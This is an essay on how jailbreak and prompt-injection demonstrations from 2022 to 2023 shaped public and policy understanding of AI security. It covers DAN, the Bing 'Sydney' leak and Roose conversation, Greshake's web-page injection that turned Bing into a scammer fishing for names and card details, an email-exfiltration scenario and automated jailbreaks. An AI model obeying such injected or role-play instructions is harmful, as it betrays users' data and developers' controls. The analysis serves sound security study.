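# How jailbreak demonstrations shaped public and policy understanding of AI security

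## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what counts as a security flaw

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an AI model to give an answer or do a task that its makers meant it to refuse. The practice became famous with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it said things OpenAI had trained it not to say, and journalists reported on them. Officials and security staff then took notice too, and in June 2026, after a jailbreak, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

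Over the same years, companies connected their models to email, files and web browsers. This exposed them to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where someone's AI assistant will read it and the assistant then acts for the attacker. Jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit related weaknesses but do very different damage. The fame of jailbreaks may have prepared people for prompt injection or distracted them from it.

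### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Little in this stage teaches the model to decline a request.

Models learn to refuse later in training, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with the replies they want, including polite refusals, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally aimed for ChatGPT to fully answer requests that looked safe and refuse outright those that looked unsafe.

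Whether a model refuses then depends heavily on how the request is worded. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, using two wordings. The model gave a full technical answer to the drier wording and flatly refused the slightly more suspicious one, though both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from judging the request to judging the answer. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. In OpenAI's tests this made answers to ambiguous questions safer, but training makes safe answers more likely without guaranteeing them.

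An access control works differently from a model's trained refusal. When someone asks a bank's server for an account balance, a program checks that person's identity against a list of permissions and either returns the balance or does not. The wording of the request cannot change the list. A model trained to refuse does not check such a list. It refuses when the context makes refusal text probable, so a user who changes the context changes the probability of a refusal.

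Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, in three small open models. Before any refusal training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of 420 harmful prompts, most of them written in well-known jailbreak styles. Training it to imitate example answers cut this to 34.3%, and training it on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to 1.2%. However, the model trained on pairs still complied with 21.8% of a second set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, and it now refused about a third of a set of harmless questions that sounded alarming. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial systems, which are much larger and have further defences, but the trade-off between letting attacks through and refusing honest users does carry over.

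One explanation for the fragility comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which compared training on a stock refusal with training on a fixed but unrelated sentence. The two behaved alike. On this account the model picks up a narrow set of phrases triggered by a coarse signal of harm, which is quick to learn and which later training can easily overwrite. (Overwriting requires retraining the model. An ordinary jailbreaker leaves the weights alone and works on the wording.)

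Companies add other protections around the model, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks a conversation and blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. Refusal training, filters and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks get past these safeguards for only one narrow kind of request, but a universal jailbreak is a single method that works for a wide range of tasks the model would otherwise refuse.

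### Who attacks and who is harmed

Prompt injection got its name before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 developers were building products on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by combining their own written instructions with whatever a customer typed. The Decoder reported that in September of that year the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how to derail a translation tool built this way. He submitted a sentence for translation that told the model to do something else, and the model followed it, even when the developer's instructions warned at length that the text might contain a trick.

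The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a website's form and a carelessly written site executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days later, Willison expressed doubt in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), describing amusement giving way to "genuine concern". By April 2023, Willison had concluded that such a fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. The company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, but made this public only on 22 September, after Willison had named it, in *Declassifying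 the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

Prompt injection attacks an application built on a model by mixing untrusted text with trusted instructions, so that the model follows the untrusted text. At first, people assumed the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could also attack by putting instructions into content that a model would fetch for the user, such as a web page. The method, which they called indirect prompt injection, worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat. They listed data theft through assistants that can read and send email as one of its uses.

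| | Who attacks | Who is harmed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Often only the maker's reputation; at worst, people the user goes on to hurt | A refused answer or task |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of someone else's application | The application's developer | Control of the application, or a look at its hidden instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who writes something the model will read | The user | The user's data, or actions in the user's name |

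Real attacks can fall into more than one of these rows. Many chat products keep some of their restrictions in hidden developer instructions, so a user can sometimes jailbreak the product by prompt injection. Sources also define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, which excludes Goodside's original example. According to Pillar Security, two standard catalogues of attacks classify jailbreaks as prompt injection.

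### The same weakness in two products

Suppose a stranger sends an office manager an email containing a line addressed to any AI that happens to read it.

The manager first uses a plain chatbot with no tools. She pastes in the email and asks for a summary. The model receives the developer's instructions, her request and the email as one run of text. It does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only ever predicts the next token, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. So it may follow the stranger's line in the email and write a limerick instead of a summary, which would waste only a minute of the manager's time.

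If the same model can also read the manager's mailbox and send messages, it becomes an agent, a model that can use tools, read private data and take actions over many steps. This time the stranger's message asks for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant opens the message, treats the stranger's request as a further instruction, finds the figures in her mailbox and sends them. It then writes the summary, which may look normal. Security staff call this data exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone who should not have it. Willison gave a similar pair of examples in a November 2023 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), in which a translation tool writes a pirate poem and an assistant called Marvin gives away its owner's email.

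The model is equally vulnerable to injection in both products, but the second allows it to do more damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an injection with limited impact in a tightly confined agent can lead to data exfiltration in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. The brief uses Willison's rule of thumb that this kind of theft requires private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If the manager's assistant can write only to approved addresses, it may still try to follow the stranger's instruction, but the figures won't reach the stranger. That restriction is an access control like the bank's, enforced by ordinary software outside the model.

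The stranger's request is also hard to filter out because it looks ordinary. A filter that looks for weapons recipes would not flag a request to forward sales figures, which the manager might make herself on any working day. It is an attack only because a stranger makes it. Willison therefore warned in March 2024 that a product sold as a prompt injection detector but trained on jailbreaks could stop the well-known chatbot tricks and still let the theft through.

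Safety training helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass secrets to an outsider fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse, and that a separate check on outgoing links covers the cases where it does not. But the same post describes a 2025 attack that succeeded in half of tests, and an attacker can try more than once. Willison argues that in security, a defence that works 99% of the time is a failure, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to leak a private conversation to his own server in October 2023, and attacks on more capable agents followed from 2025.

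### Why a rude answer seemed not to count

Security teams receive more reports than they can act on, and they sort them with rules older than chatbots. Broadly, a flaw counts as a security flaw if it lets someone cross a boundary they should not be able to cross and somebody is harmed as a result. A boundary is a line between parties with different rights, such as two people with accounts on one computer. Microsoft's criteria for Windows are whether a reported flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant a fix.

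The rule excludes features that look like security to a layperson. When an administrator of a Windows machine tries to make an important change, a consent prompt appears. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* does not count bypassing this prompt as a vulnerability, because the prompt is not a security boundary. The administrator already has the right to make the change.

To people with those habits, an early jailbreak looked like a weak security flaw. The person who typed the request also read the answer, and nobody else's data was exposed. The offending text was often available elsewhere, and the developer could not issue a patch in the usual sense, since more training only changes how likely a jailbreak is to work. Willison called the most common result a "screenshot attack", an embarrassment for the company. In March 2024 he knew of no real case in which a jailbroken model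 had enabled a crime its user could not otherwise have committed. NVIDIA makes the case formally in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that failures such as adversarial prompts resemble vulnerabilities but do not meet the definition used by CVE, the worldwide catalogue of software flaws. NVIDIA publishes models of its own, so it has a stake in the answer.

That reasoning is flawed because the usual test considers only harm to the people who own or use the system. The victims of a serious jailbreak would be other people, such as the target of a weapon or a company whose network the user breaks into with the model's help. Willison's remark is also dated. Nguyen and colleagues cite two incidents, from 2025 and early 2026, in which attackers used prompts to get past models' safeguards during real intrusions. It is harder to decide whether a refusal should count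 as a security boundary when it blocks help with hacking than when it blocks a swear word.

Indirect prompt injection clearly meets the traditional test for a security flaw. David C compares it to a "confused deputy", a long-recognised type of flaw in which a component with high privileges acts on behalf of someone with few. The stranger has no right to access the manager's mailbox but can do so through the assistant, which has that right. In David C's view, the only new element is that a language model is "inherently confusable", whereas programmers can fix a classical confused deputy.

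### What would show that the demonstrations mattered

Most jailbreak stories used the forbidden-output framing, in which a weakness in a model appears as a chatbot saying something it is supposed to refuse. This arguably helped, because screenshots that needed no technical training to understand showed a wide public that developers did not fully control their systems. It may also have drawn people and funds into red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately attacking it, which AI developers borrowed from the military and from computer security. But the framing could also lead people to think of AI security as keeping chatbots polite, and so to test for the wrong thing and buy the wrong defences. Willison complained in 2024 of readers who dismissed prompt injection because they disliked censorship and wanted models without filters. He is an advocate on this issue, but the confusion he describes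 is specific enough to look for elsewhere.

The most direct evidence of influence is a statement by an official or a security manager that a particular demonstration led to a particular decision. Such statements are most credible when people made them at the time and had nothing to gain by them. The wording of a policy can also show influence, for instance where it defines a security test by the harmful text a model might produce and leaves out what an agent might do. Scope rules are better evidence than wording because they commit an organisation. A bug bounty, for example, pays outsiders for reporting security flaws and lists which kinds count, so a change to the list shows that the organisation has changed its view of what a flaw is. Spending on contests, staff or testing contracts is similar evidence, provided the records show what the money was for.

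Dates are easy to find but can mislead about how jailbreaks influenced work on prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues published in 2023, soon after the first wave of ChatGPT jailbreaks, and they mention those jailbreaks. But they also cite their concern that companies were rushing to connect models to search engines and office software without adequate protection, and the prompt injection research they built on had begun before ChatGPT was public. Apparent delays can mislead too. OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never go away two months after it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and a company has far more reason to discuss an attack once it sells a product the attack threatens. So the three years between Willison naming prompt injection and OpenAI's admission don't necessarily show that forbidden answers had held everyone's attention.

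## DAN and Bing Chat: the first stories, 2022 to 2023

Four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Willison described jailbreaking it as a party game. Players first got the chatbot to lecture them about crime, then had to talk it into giving a detailed list of crimes. He found working out how to do this "gloriously entertaining". Getahun (2023) wrote in *Breaking ChatGPT*, for Business Insider, that users had tried to make the chatbot break its rules since its release, and that the earliest versions often did so when simply asked to ignore them.

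The jailbreak that made the practice famous dates from December 2022. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual restrictions. He called the character DAN, for "Do Anything Now". His Reddit post about it rose to the top of the forum for ChatGPT users, but few people elsewhere noticed. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected OpenAI of intervening, so they reworded it and numbered the new versions. On 4 February 2023 a user with the handle SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a made-up threat to the character's existence, and this version went viral.

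The threat was empty because users cannot switch ChatGPT off. The Post, with help from the computer scientist Luis Ceze, explained that it worked because people threatened with death would plausibly respond with fear and compliance.

### What the DAN stories called the harm

The general press covered DAN 5.0 within days. CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) appeared on 6 February, and Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* appeared the same week. The Post's interview with Walker followed on 14 February.

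| | Harm described | People quoted | Result of the outlet's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | Violent content, encouragement of illegal activity, political opinions | Reddit users | Praise of Donald Trump and a violent haiku, then a refusal to make the haiku more violent |
| Vice | Racism and other hateful speech, conspiracy theories | The maker of DAN 6.0; Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face | Refusals to give the worst word it knew or a government secret |
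| The Washington Post | Bigotry, propaganda, instructions for a phishing scam | Walker; Ceze; the start-up founder Kevin Liu | None reported |

None of the three articles used the word "security". OpenAI declined to comment to Vice and the Post and did not reply to CNBC in time, so readers heard nothing from the company about what kind of problem a jailbreak was. (In April its new bug bounty left jailbreaks out.)

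CNBC opened its story by overstating the jailbreak, telling readers it would get them whatever content they wanted. In its reporters' tests, described further down, ChatGPT returned to its normal behaviour after a few questions. CNBC concluded that the jailbreak "works sporadically at best", and Reddit users reported the same problem. Readers who finished the story learned, correctly, that both ChatGPT's refusals and the methods of getting past them were unreliable.

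Vice gave more space to a political quarrel. The maker of DAN 6.0 said he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" built into ChatGPT and wanted to expose them and help programmers find failures. Right-wing influencers were calling the chatbot "woke". Vice defended the restrictions, which it traced to years of research on how models trained on internet text reproduce prejudice. A reader could easily have concluded that the argument over jailbreaks was about censorship, an attitude Willison complained about in 2024. But Vice also printed a sound technical point from Jernite, who said that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited" and that cleaning up the training data instead would cost far more.

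The Post came closest to writing a security story. It mentioned scams, warned of real dangers if more powerful systems had equally flimsy safeguards, and noted that researchers had found a drug-discovery system could also find lethal weapons. It described prompt injection as a way for users to get software to reveal its hidden data or instructions, which was the normal understanding in mid-February 2023. That description gave readers no reason to suspect that a stranger could use the technique against them.

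Outlets for specialists described much the same harm. Lawfare, which covers national security law and policy, asked how easily people could trick ChatGPT into doing what its makers had forbidden, such as becoming "the foulest of bigots". SoS-VO's *Jailbreak Trick Breaks ChatGPT Content Safeguards*, a short notice for security researchers, summarized a report from the trade publication Dark Reading, which had relayed CNBC's story. CNBC had reported that the general ChatGPT forum had nearly 200,000 subscribers, many of them swapping harmless tips. In the notice, this was exaggerated into a forum of more than 200,000 devoted to getting around ChatGPT's content policies.

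Journalists began applying the word "security" to jailbreaks in April. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) listed jailbreaking first among the ways to abuse language models, and also warned of leaked personal information and help for scammers. A few days later, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg profile of Alex Albert, who ran a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. When TechCentral reprinted the profile as *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023), its summary line added that people like Albert "expose potential security holes". The vocabulary had changed in two months, but "security" now covered both jailbreaking for fun and using chatbots to steal from people.

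### Who the jailbreakers were

Where the journalists had quoted a handful of people, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) drew on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, before DAN became news. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, and many participants shared their screens to show an attack as they explained it. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped 265 labels into 16 categories, and used these to develop an account of what people were doing and why, rather than to test a hypothesis. By the last interviews little new was emerging, which is the usual reason to stop in this kind of research.

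Eight of the participants had doctorates, and the group's employers included Microsoft, Google, the AI companies Scale AI and Robust Intelligence, and several universities. The participants also included a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

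Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Curiosity was a common motive, and many mentioned the credit they earned on social media, where one person's request for a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* had reached 100,000 people. Some did the work professionally, and one hoped to get a job doing it. Many also had serious worries. One participant meant screenshots of forbidden answers as a public warning that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control, because it would "break down immediately" when faced with a clever opponent.

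The study can't show that jailbreakers in general meant no harm. Inie and colleagues recruited people who had published their methods, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. Someone who quietly used a jailbreak to write scam emails would not have been in the sample.

Several participants thought the press was focusing on the wrong outputs. One accepted that a company needs a customer-service bot that does not insult people, but doubted that offensive text mattered beyond that. Another asked who would care about a rude reply in a private chat, and saw a problem only when an attack affected someone other than the attacker. This participant cited a website that wrote and illustrated stories for children. An acquaintance had made it produce pictures of beheadings after hearing an explanation of prompt injection. The harms participants raised most often were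 misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into any system that relies on ordinary language.

So some of the people who popularized the forbidden-output framing did not believe in it. But the sample is a poor guide to what the thousands of people trying DAN on Reddit thought. The acknowledgements list Goodside, Willison and Greshake among the participants, and those three did more than almost anyone else to make prompt injection known.

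The interviews also help explain why journalists mixed up their terms. When asked what they called the activity, six participants said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", four "prompt injection" and two "jailbreaking", and many used more than one name. Inie and colleagues adopted "red-teaming" for the whole practice, though only a minority of participants used the term.

Companies were learning from these amateurs. Inie and colleagues report that AI developers urgently needed people to test their models and used public collections of jailbreaks as a resource. One professional red-teamer described starting with a formal academic framework, finding it unsuited to systems that answer in text, and turning to what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months. This is first-hand evidence that the public demonstrations influenced how companies tested their models, but it comes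 from one anonymous employee and concerns methods, not budgets or policy.

### Bing Chat's leaked instructions and "Sydney"

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing, built on OpenAI's technology and open at first to a limited group of testers. Within a month it was the subject of three stories about security or closely related issues. The stories are useful to compare because they involved very different attacks on the same product.

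Kevin Liu, a student on leave from Stanford University, got Bing Chat to print its hidden instructions the day after its launch. The instructions, described in Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, told it to keep that name secret, and listed rules on matters such as copyright and hurtful jokes. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same text with a different method on Thursday, which showed that the chatbot had not made it up. By Friday Liu's original prompt no longer worked, but he soon found a replacement. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were genuine and called them part of an "evolving list of controls".

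Nobody lost private data, and the rules were harmless. But Ars Technica reported that the model handles its hidden instructions and the conversation as one document. A thoughtful reader could have inferred that text from any other source might steer the model too.

Other accounts of the leak were less useful. *Bing chatbot says it feels 'violated and exposed' after attack*, a news report reposted by WebJosh, presented the chatbot as the victim. *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, mentioned security flaws, but its summary is machine-generated and the OECD does not present it as its own view.

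On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) reports that when he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, the chatbot produced text about wanting to be free, to hack computers and to spread misinformation. After about an hour it called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and told him that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him tips and links, then went back to writing that it loved him.

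Only part of Roose's conversation with Bing Chat was a jailbreak. He was deliberately testing what the chatbot would say, and Microsoft's safety filter deleted one answer, about a deadly virus and nuclear access codes, just after it appeared. But he had not asked for the declarations of love, which showed that the model could go badly wrong in a long conversation even when the user was trying to change the subject.

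Roose concluded that factual errors were no longer the biggest problem with such systems. He feared they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards destructive acts, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts of their own. But he also wrote that the chatbot had no feelings, could "only talk about" hacking, and might have been imitating science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. A fair reading of the column was that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not predict. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had answered as it did.

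### A web page that turned the assistant against its user

Greshake and colleagues showed that the danger could come from a stranger, whereas Roose had imagined it coming from the model. They first demonstrated indirect prompt injection on mock applications. After their paper appeared in February, they gained access to Bing Chat and found that the attack worked there too. An optional feature of Microsoft's Edge browser let the chatbot read the page a user had open. The researchers put instructions on a page, hidden from human readers, and then chatted with Bing while the page was open.

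In one test, a researcher posed as a journalist and asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked friendly questions about the user's work and pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website with a "special code", which was the name in scrambled form. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify a reporter or whistle-blower. Roose had worried about this kind of influence over users, but here an outsider supplied the purpose. The researchers' instructions told the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion and left it to generate the tactics.

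Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* reported a version in which the chatbot asked for credit card details, supposedly to place an order. The user did not have to ask about the page containing the attacker's instructions or do anything unusual. In principle, the attacker did not need to own the page, since the instructions could be in a comment posted on someone else's site.

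Greshake and colleagues ran their Bing tests on pages stored on their own computers, because planting instructions on the public web could have harmed real users. They did not measure how often the attack succeeded or whether ordinary people would fall for it, and they noted that some of the chatbot's attempts at deception were blatant. They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem but said that whether it counted as a new vulnerability was a "grey area", since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. Their work showed that the attack was possible and that the instructions were easy to write, since many worked on the first attempt.

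A footnote in the paper reports that, by the time of writing, Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a jailbreak but would follow the same kind of prompt when it read one on a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages but not web content. Jailbreak publicity could explain this gap if it led Microsoft to picture its attacker as a user seeking forbidden answers. A hurried launch could also explain it, because typed messages are the obvious thing to filter first. Nothing Microsoft published at the time settles which explanation is right.

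### Which story got a response

The Sydney conversation spread fastest. Two days after Roose's column, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the conversation was perhaps the most prominent example of the new Bing's odd behaviour, and described Microsoft and OpenAI hurrying to reassure the public. Scott had told Roose that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations. Microsoft had announced changes by 18 February, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), and it did limit the chatbot's conversations. The following week, The Ringer (2023) interviewed Roose about his "very creepy Valentine's Day".

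Microsoft responded to the web page attack by telling Vice that it was "taking appropriate action", that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, and that customers should be careful with sensitive personal information. OpenAI did not respond. Microsoft also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the GitHub hosting service where the researchers had put their demonstration, but an attacker could use any other website. Rehberger next found a way to steal data through the chatbot, and Microsoft fixed that flaw. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, records that he reported it on 8 April 2023 and that Microsoft told him of a fix more than two months later, on 15 June.

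These dates support the conclusion that a widely read story about alarming text could change a product in days, and that Microsoft had a ready way of responding to it. They don't prove that Microsoft cared more about embarrassment than about theft, because the problems were not equally hard. Shortening conversations meant changing a setting, while making a language model ignore instructions in the text it reads was an unsolved research problem. Even after Microsoft had accepted the report, closing off one route by which data could leave took engineering work.

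Engineers were also paying attention to prompt injection before the general public was. On 1 March, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* called letting chatbots read text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". On the same day, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers with a message format that marked whether text came from the developer or the user. Vice noticed that OpenAI's notes presented this as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". The company was far more hopeful than it would be in December 2025, but its engineers were clearly still thinking about prompt injection despite DAN's fame.

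In February, Vice's technology section, Motherboard, covered DAN as a matter of racism and conspiracy theories. A few weeks later it covered the Bing attack as a threat to users' personal information and quoted Greshake on security boundaries. The framing changed because the researchers had brought Motherboard a different kind of attack, one with a victim. This is evidence that journalists could see AI security as more than a matter of chatbots saying offensive things.

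Researchers nevertheless felt that the public was overlooking more serious risks. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Greshake wrote that leaked prompts, jailbreaks and biases were "not even scratching the surface". TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* reported complaints from security experts that indirect prompt injection received too little attention, and described one attempt to publicise it. Around the start of May, a campaigner named Giardina set up a website called "Bring Sydney Back". When a visitor opened it in Edge with the page-reading feature switched on, text on the site brought back Bing Chat's Sydney persona. Sydney was famous for declaring its love to a columnist, and Giardina used that fame to interest people in an attack that could be used to rob them. A well-known story about forbidden text could therefore help publicise injection, even though such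 stories could also compete with it for attention.

### The case for the early coverage

In February 2023, ChatGPT could not search the web, open a mailbox or send a message, so jailbreaking it produced only text. Journalists writing about DAN named bigotry, propaganda and bad advice, the harms that such a system could plausibly cause. Their stories can look naive in hindsight because they leave out risks such as email theft, which depended on features ChatGPT did not yet have.

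Willison's own account of the danger supports this defence. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, he said prompt injection went "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" when developers gave models tools. He was referring to systems that appeared or spread in the spring of 2023, including ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services. Press coverage shifted as the products changed, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* described Rehberger's demonstration that text hidden on a web page could enter a chat through one plugin and trigger another, so that ChatGPT carried out actions the user had never requested.

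The defence works less well for Bing Chat. It too could do little except talk, but from its first day it drew on web pages that anyone could have written. An attacker who controlled its words could harm users without making it send an email, by having it ask for a name or a card number and supply a link. Roose's reassurance about hacking was true but left this risk out. He could hardly have known better on 16 February, since the researchers had not yet tried their attack on Bing. He would have had to infer the risk from the posts that Goodside and Willison had published the previous September.

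The early stories also differed in what readers could do about them. The DAN and Sydney stories gave readers good reason to distrust a company's assurances about what its chatbot would never say, but no particular reason to use it differently. The Bing attack gave them reason to switch off the page-reading feature, or at least to refuse if a chatbot asked for a credit card. That advice reached fewer people, at a time when chatbots were about to gain many more ways to act. On 10 May, with plugins already in use, the Associated Press reported on plans for a public hacking contest under the headline *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023), which still used the older idea of jailbreaking.

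## The DEF CON contest of 2023 and the White House definition of red-teaming

About two weeks before the contest opened, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several other institutions gave journalists a new kind of jailbreak to write about. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and companies could often block a particular prompt once it became known. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) showed that a computer could produce jailbreaks automatically and almost without limit, and that jailbreaks developed using freely available models also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

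### What readers learned about automated jailbreaks

Metz (2023) reported the finding in the New York Times on 27 July, in a story that began on the first page of the print edition's business section. Metz described the danger as hate speech, disinformation and instructions for making a bomb, and reported growing concern that chatbots could flood the internet with false and dangerous information. Because the researchers had developed their method on freely available models, Metz also covered the dispute over Meta's decision to give its models away. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" and thought that more such discoveries could lead to legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said they were working on stronger protections.

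Magazines gave much the same picture, repeating the DAN story with some mathematics added. Discover's *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content* listed answers on disposing of a body, committing tax fraud and destroying humanity. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* explained how developers train models to avoid racist, sexist or dangerous replies.

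The researchers were not especially worried about such answers. On the paper's website, they argued that hand-written jailbreaks were already so common that theirs added little harm for now. They expected the risk to grow as companies moved towards systems that take "autonomous actions" based on public material, such as web search results. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said the direct harm from toxic text "may not be especially severe" and that the concern was attackers hijacking systems that run without human supervision.

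Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated something close to this in February, when Bing Chat blocked a kind of prompt in the chat box but obeyed it on a web page. The researchers behind the most widely reported jailbreak of the summer gave the danger to agents as their main reason for concern, but Metz's story did not mention it. The story quoted Fredrikson only on how chatbots could persuade people to believe disinformation. The closest it came to the subject was an earlier test of OpenAI's technology, in which outside testers found that the system could potentially hire a person to solve a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

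The researchers had made the omission easy. Their experiments tested whether chatbots would give objectionable answers, so a journalist who reported what the team had demonstrated would have written about those answers. The university's announcement also began with them and turned to autonomous systems later.

Specialists did not keep the two problems apart either. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the automation "obviously a big deal" and thought it mattered even more that the attacks worked on commercial chatbots. But Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, called the attacks prompt injection, although the paper he was discussing was about jailbreaking, in which users get a chatbot to give them answers it would normally refuse. If a leading security expert used the terms interchangeably, newspaper readers had little chance of telling them apart.

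### How a cancelled contest became a White House event

The plan for a public contest was older than ChatGPT. Sven Cattell, a mathematician, had founded the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. He tells the story in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. At the August 2022 conference, he set up image generators for visitors to play with, and people tested them for racial and gender bias and much else. Two professional red-teamers, one from OpenAI, agreed with him that hackers would be good at finding faults in such systems. The conference's managers hesitated because contestants would produce hate speech on site, which would violate the code of conduct. They told Cattell to get support from some AI companies first.

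A few companies were interested, but they all lost interest after ChatGPT came out, which Cattell blames on the publicity. People were posting thousands of tweets, without first warning OpenAI, about harmful things ChatGPT had produced, and the same happened to other companies as they released models. Colleagues inside the companies understood that the AI Village wanted to report flaws privately, but the lawyers and communications staff saw it as more people making their lives difficult. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

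According to Cattell, the screenshots of early jailbreaks at first stopped organised public testing. This is unusually direct testimony about their effect, and he had no obvious reason to invent it, though he wrote it after the event.

Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan. The organisers tested their ideas on 30 community college students, then ran a trial at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in early March. There they met an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office liked the idea because it fitted the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding statement of principles the office had published in October 2022. White House support changed the companies' position, because a public announcement by the president's staff needed approval from each firm's leadership.

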